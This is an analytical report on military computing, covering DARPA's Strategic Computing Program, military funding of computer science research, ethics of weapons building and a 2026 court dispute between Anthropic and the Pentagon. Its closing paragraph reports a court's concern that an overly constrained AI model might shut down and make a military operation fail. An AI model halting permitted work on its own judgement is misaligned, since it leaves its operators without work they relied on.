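*Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a task force report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called DARPA "absolutely right" to drive the research with three specific problems. But the task force's members couldn't agree on how soon the applications would work. As an illustration, they compared a laboratory demonstration that might use 100 rules and take a day to respond with a life-or-death system that might need 10,000 rules and an answer in one second.

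Roland and Shiman report that two of the most eminent people in the study openly doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA said. Frederick Brooks had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett ran MITRE, which had done much of the work on the SAGE air defence system. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they couldn't yet solve. So some people who wanted the armed forces to have better computers supported the first claim.

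DARPA's radar example was also weaker than it seemed. With an expert system, engineers might have changed a few rules in an hour and saved several days. But someone would still have had to notice the enemy's trick and think of an answer, and the first radar to meet it would still have lost the planes.

### What the three applications achieved

The land vehicle made progress and then lost its backing. According to the Good Science Project, it followed a road for about 1,000 metres at roughly 3.6 km/h in its first demonstration, in May 1985. In later demonstrations it reached 20 km/h. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had chosen itself, steering around gullies, bushes and rocks.

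Shadows and changes in the light could upset the Autonomous Land Vehicle's vision. The contractor, Martin Marietta, spent much of its time preparing for the next demonstration. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. The Army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

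Jacky (1989), in *AI and military needs (robotic vehicle)*, a message to the Usenet group sci.military, said that the vehicle had fallen far short of its goals and had run off the road at the first demonstration open to the press. He was right that it fell short of its goals, but the speed he described, a couple of kilometres an hour, fits the first trial and not the later ones. According to Jacky, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks told a conference in 1987 that researchers outside the project were doing better work for less money.

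The pilot's associate never reached an operational cockpit. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. Its designers expected faster computers to fix this, but other problems were harder to solve. The separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and the software could not reliably recognise some manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. By about 1991 it was clear that the project would not produce a usable system.

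Battle management was the most successful application. At Pearl Harbor, developers installed a test system beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and fed it the same data that the staff received. Naval officers tried it and told the developers what to change. By 1987, it could cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes. A second system went to sea in 1986, and the Navy found it useful even though it could not yet keep up with events.

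The Navy's results are evidence that the AI of the 1980s had some use to the armed forces, but they are weaker evidence about combat. They show hours saved on planning, while CPSR was worried about relying on AI to judge an enemy's intentions during an attack.

### Was the research worth a billion dollars?

DARPA spent roughly $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, but the goal of general machine intelligence faded well before the funding ended. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that the programme disappeared from annual reports and congressional testimony after 1988, and judges that it "over-promised and under-delivered". Researchers built useful expert systems for narrow jobs, but never a general one that could serve many applications. She makes an exception for speech recognition and language understanding, which moved into military and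 commercial use.

The Good Science Project is much more favourable, and its best evidence also comes from speech recognition. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognise 1,000 words in real time with more than 90% accuracy, and DARPA's managers never had to lower their 10,000-word goal. The group argues that the cancelled land vehicle may have done more for research than the other two applications combined.

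That argument depends on the NavLab, a cheaper spin-off test vehicle that DARPA began paying Carnegie Mellon for in about 1986. Its builders did not have to prepare constant demonstrations. Dean Pomerleau, a student there, trained a neural network to steer by learning from example images of roads, so nobody had to write rules for driving. In 1995 a later NavLab steered itself for 98% of a trip from Washington to San Diego, using a system that combined this approach with a more traditional one.

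It is hard to say how much of this needed the Strategic Computing Program. Carnegie Mellon already had a robot vehicle, and speech researchers had kept working through the 1970s after DARPA cut their funding. Frederick Brooks had recommended that the Pentagon build on powerful small computers, which the commercial market was already improving. Roland and Shiman consider his advice prophetic and say the programme neither foresaw that development nor led it. They think the programme's success depended on what people thought it was for. DARPA commissioned their history and later withdrew its support, so they had little reason to flatter the agency.

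DARPA's programme mostly failed to deliver the three military machines it had planned. It did better as a subsidy for computer science, though its $1 billion was more than the agency's computing office had spent in its first two decades. The critics were right about the deadlines, but they were too pessimistic if they expected nothing useful to come of the work.

### Military AI in 2025 and 2026

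Much of the later progress in AI came from technology firms, which improved it mainly for shopping, games and food delivery during years of estrangement between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The armed forces have since adopted the technology.

The US military's Maven system uses AI to pick out possible targets in satellite and drone images, and NATO bought a version of it in 2025. In Ukraine, some drones can follow a target an operator has selected and finish the attack after jamming cuts the radio link. These are not fully autonomous weapons in the sense used here, because a person chose the target. AI also helps staff sort information and draft documents, and Undark reports that some fighter jets have AI systems that keep them from flying into the ground.

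The first claim is therefore out of date. It was about the machines of the 1980s, and it was largely correct about the land vehicle and the pilot's associate.

The second claim has fared badly too. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 212 km desert course in a DARPA race. The winner averaged about 30 km/h. It went four times as far as the 1983 plan had required, but at half the plan's top speed and without facing an enemy. In 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced human pilot in all five of DARPA's simulated dogfights. CPSR may well have been right that nobody could write common sense down as rules, but this mattered less than CPSR expected because the AI that succeeded learned from examples.

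Their worry about unexpected events has held up better. Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI weapons may be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings and may weaken human oversight. An enemy has a strong incentive to create such surroundings, as the pilots who fooled the radar did. This is a good reason to distrust particular weapons, but it doesn't rule out an AI that could cope as well as a soldier.

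Better performance does not answer the third claim. DARPA now has a programme called ASIMOV to study how well autonomous weapons could follow ethical norms. According to The New Republic, the agency set aside $5 million for it, with $22 million to follow in 2025. Good results would matter a great deal to someone who opposes these weapons because they might kill the wrong people, but not to someone who thinks a machine should never decide whom to kill, even when it would choose correctly.

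## Military funding and the purposes of weapons

Three chapters of *Computers in Battle* address questions that would remain even if every military computer worked perfectly. Clark Thomborson wrote about the military's share of computer science funding, Lenny Siegel and John Markoff about the economy that high technology was creating, and John Ladd about ends and means in war.

### Who paid for computer science

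This report uses a 1986 magazine article by Thomborson, then at Berkeley and publishing as Clark Thompson, in place of his chapter. *Military Control of Over Half of Computer Science Research Is Excessive* describes a rapid change in funding. In 1976 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian agency for basic science, paid for 69% of basic research in academic computer science. By 1985 it paid for about 31%, less than the Defense Department did. Including applied research, he concluded, military agencies directed more than half of the field's academic research.

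The trend was clear, but "more than half" was an estimate. *Military direction of academic CS research* explained that nobody had exact figures for money from companies, states and the universities themselves, so he allowed $25 million for it. The NSF's share may have fallen mainly because military spending grew faster, not because the NSF spent less. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* described a study by a committee of computing theorists that found a "dramatic rise" in federal support for the field.

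The word "directed" is harder to defend, because budget figures show who paid for research but not who chose the topics.

### How money can steer research without orders

Thompson's evidence that military funding was steering research came mostly from what he had seen around him. Most of Berkeley's theoretical computer scientists had just taken a 15% cut in their NSF grant. He took this to mean that even theorists now had to apply for military money. He thought it didn't much matter if a few people adjusted their research to suit a sponsor, but it would matter if the whole field did.

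Thompson's most telling example was a professor who refused to send a student's dissertation to a colleague in Czechoslovakia. The report was marked for unlimited distribution, so no rule prevented this, but the professor feared offending his military sponsor. Sometimes the pressure was more direct. Researchers in DARPA's Strategic Computing Program had to submit papers to their funding agent 30, 60 or 90 days before publication. In 1981 DARPA asked university chip designers to keep foreigners away from their equipment. Caltech agreed, but Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused. Their refusal suggests universities still had some power to resist, and Thompson worried mainly about how long they could continue to do so.

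He also thought the money discouraged criticism. A computer scientist who attacked SDI or Strategic Computing was threatening the field's income. These projects would almost certainly not deliver what Congress had been told to expect, but they would produce some science, some grants and perhaps something useful to civilians. Researchers could therefore "rationally support" any of them. This would explain much of what Jacky called evasion, without assuming that anybody was lying.

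Thompson wanted computer scientists to press the NSF's governing board to lobby Congress for civilian projects worth billions of dollars. He proposed that the Commerce Department fund common standards for networks and operating systems and put summaries of all federally funded research online. He also wanted the Defense Department to stop paying for "grandiose and impossible" projects, but he did not ask universities to refuse military money.

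### What military money had already built

Defenders of military funding could point to DARPA's impressive record. The agency had paid for the Arpanet, much of early artificial intelligence, and time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. The researchers it funded had often chosen their own problems. In *Military funding in mathematics*, the mathematician Thurston (1987) credited DARPA with a "crucial role" in the development of computer science as a discipline.

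Thompson could accept most of this. He recalled that a single Defense Department grant had once supported everything from hardware to theory, and complained that funding had since become narrower in scope. He also cited the Mansfield amendment, a 1969 law that required Pentagon research to have a direct military purpose. Congress soon relaxed the rule, but he still thought it unwise to rely on the armed forces for basic science.

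The Arpanet's history supports both sides of the debate over military funding. Thompson complained that most federal money for networking had gone into a military version of it, and warned that without strong civilian funding the country would get a "tower of Babel" of computers that couldn't communicate with each other. In 1986 the NSF began building a national research network, which used DARPA's protocols and became the backbone of the early internet. The military had paid for the technology, but a civilian agency had to spend public money to spread it, which is roughly what Thompson wanted.

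### Telling steering from support

Whether military money changed researchers' work depends on what the same people would have studied with someone else's money. A success like the Arpanet doesn't show that military money left them free. Grant proposals that mention the battlefield don't show that it changed their work either, since scientists learn to describe what they already want to do in the sponsor's language.

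Researchers could test whether military money changes what scientists study by comparing people who narrowly won a military grant with people who narrowly missed one. If both groups went on to study similar things, the money mostly supported work the winners would have done anyway. Researchers could also check whether the Berkeley theorists who turned to the Pentagon after the cut continued with the same mathematics or moved to problems in radar. Testing the claim about silence would require checking whether scientists became less critical of SDI after they took its money. Thompson made none of these comparisons, so he offered a plausible mechanism and a few examples but did not show how much military money had changed the field.

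Later work has better evidence of what the sponsors want. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, searched 7,187 documents from the Defense Department's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Suchman had led CPSR's early discussions. One call for "blue sky" basic research said that such work had no specific application in mind but must relate to long-term national security needs. Another, addressed to historically Black colleges, suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery.

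These calls show that the military tried to steer research, but not how far the funded scientists went along with it. Widder and colleagues also argue that academic interests in turn help shape what the military asks for.

The military's current share depends on what one counts. In fiscal year 2024, the Defense Department supplied 44% of the federal money that universities spent on computing research and development, and the NSF supplied 35%, according to *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, a table from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. Another NCSES table, *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*, counts money that agencies committed that year and leaves out development. It puts the Defense Department's share at only 20% and the NSF's at 60%. This second table is closer to Thompson's figures, which also covered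 research, and it suggests that civilian funding has recovered strongly since 1985. Some universities still depend heavily on the military. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding, across all fields, from the Defense Department.

### The dual economy

Economists call an economy "dual" when it has two sectors with very different technology, productivity and pay. Siegel and Markoff wrote a chapter on the "emerging dual economy", but this report relies instead on a book they published two years earlier. That book suggests that they meant a division between well-paid professionals and badly paid production workers. They may also have meant a division between military and civilian industry, which the term would fit equally well.

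Siegel and Markoff (1985), in *The High Cost of High Tech*, described Silicon Valley's workforce as "sharply stratified" by education. Engineers and managers, most of them white men, were at the top. They bought homes near their offices and drove up the price of housing. "Maria", a 26-year-old refugee from Argentina, was near the bottom. She left a factory job at $4.10 an hour when she had a baby, because childcare would have taken most of her pay. For two years she illegally assembled circuit boards at home for a subcontractor who used about a hundred women, mostly immigrants and refugees. She quit when the subcontractor asked her to wash the boards in solvent heated on her kitchen stove. She had studied chemistry and knew that the fumes could make her son seriously ill.

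Publishers Weekly's *The High Cost of High Tech* called the book "informed, restrained and evenhanded", while Kirkus Reviews found it "relentlessly pessimistic" and "frequently illogical". Maria's story is good evidence that such work existed, and the number of women working for the same subcontractor suggests her case wasn't rare. But to show that a dual economy was *emerging*, the two men would have needed figures showing that the pay gap was growing or that fewer people were crossing it.

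Maria's story also has no clear connection with weapons. She had heard that her boards were for companies such as Apple and Memorex, which sold to civilians. An argument against military spending would need evidence that a dollar spent on weapons electronics produced a more unequal set of jobs than a dollar spent elsewhere.

The record of military inventions is weaker evidence against this argument than it was against Thompson's. The armed forces were important early customers for computer chips and helped create Silicon Valley, but an industry can produce great wealth that is badly distributed.

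### Ladd on ends and means

In a 1989 essay, "Computers and Moral Responsibility", Ladd wrote that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so one person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. The argument below is a reconstruction from that essay and the title of his chapter, and Ladd may have put the steps differently.

1. A weapon is a means, and nobody can fully judge a means without considering its end. A defender of the builders could agree and say that this clears them. The same rifle can protect a village or raid it, so the moral question is for the person who fires it.
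2. Some weapons suit only a narrow range of ends, so their builders can't leave the question to the user. A warhead designed to destroy a city is an example. Against this, a government may build the warhead to deter an attack, in the hope that nobody ever uses it. That is a serious reply, though the builders must then defend threatening a city.
3. A good end doesn't justify every means. The usual objection is that terrible weapons save lives by ending wars sooner. Dunlap (1999), in *Technology*, quotes the poet John Donne making this claim for artillery in 1621, and remarks that French troops under bombardment at Dien Bien Phu would have found it preposterous. One siege can't refute a claim about total deaths, but the claim needs evidence for each new weapon. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) adds that states which let necessity override their moral commitments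 weaken the rules of international behaviour and make war more likely.
4. People who knowingly help to build a weapon share responsibility for its foreseeable uses. But a large program has hundreds of authors, and if one resigns, the employer can hire another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a further difficulty, the "responsibility gap": as people lose direct control over complex machines, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for what the machines do.
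5. So the builders have to judge a weapon's purpose as well as its performance.

Ladd's view of responsibility answers part of the objection about large teams. If responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, a programmer can't escape it by pointing to 500 colleagues. Resigning may do less good if someone else would take the job, but a programmer who stays has still taken part.

The argument is most convincing for people who know what their work is for. *Computing, research, and war* notes that the mathematician John von Neumann helped set up the calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs. He could hardly have said that the use of those bombs did not concern him. A theorist whose algorithm is used in a missile 20 years later is in a very different position, so the argument gives little reason to avoid open basic research.

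### What is left once a system works

In the autumn of 1987 Borenstein, a computer scientist who had had little contact with the military, flew to Bavaria to advise a NATO working group on improving its computers. He wrote that the trip amazed his old friends, although the Defense Department had paid for his entire graduate programme (Borenstein, 1989). Whether it makes sense to give such help depends on the engineer's objection to the system. An engineer who fears that a warning system will start a war by accident has a good reason to help fix it, but one who objects to a weapon's purpose has a reason not to help, since better software would make the weapon more useful.

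"Will they work?" is therefore a much better question about some systems than about others. Most of the objection to the computers that warn of nuclear attack was that they were unreliable. If they became trustworthy, the main remaining danger would be that governments would feel safer adopting launch-on-warning.

Even a missile defence that worked might have made Soviet leaders fear that the United States could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles that survived to retaliate. That would have given them a reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis. Thompson's complaint would also have applied, perhaps more strongly, because a successful SDI would probably have attracted more money and researchers.

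A 2026 dispute involved both kinds of objection. The AI company Anthropic, which already supplied the US military, refused to let it use the company's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive said that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, but that they might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. More capable AI could remove his objection to the weapons, but it would make the surveillance more worrying.

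The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful purpose". Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that a senior official, Emil Michael, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". The insult reflected a real objection to leaving such judgements to the people who build weapons, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, but would not agree to the two uses. One company's refusal may change little, since OpenAI, a rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government punishing Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

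The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court upheld a separate designation, made under another law, by two votes to one. C4ISRNet's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. So the Pentagon's argument was also about reliability. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) reviewed the case.
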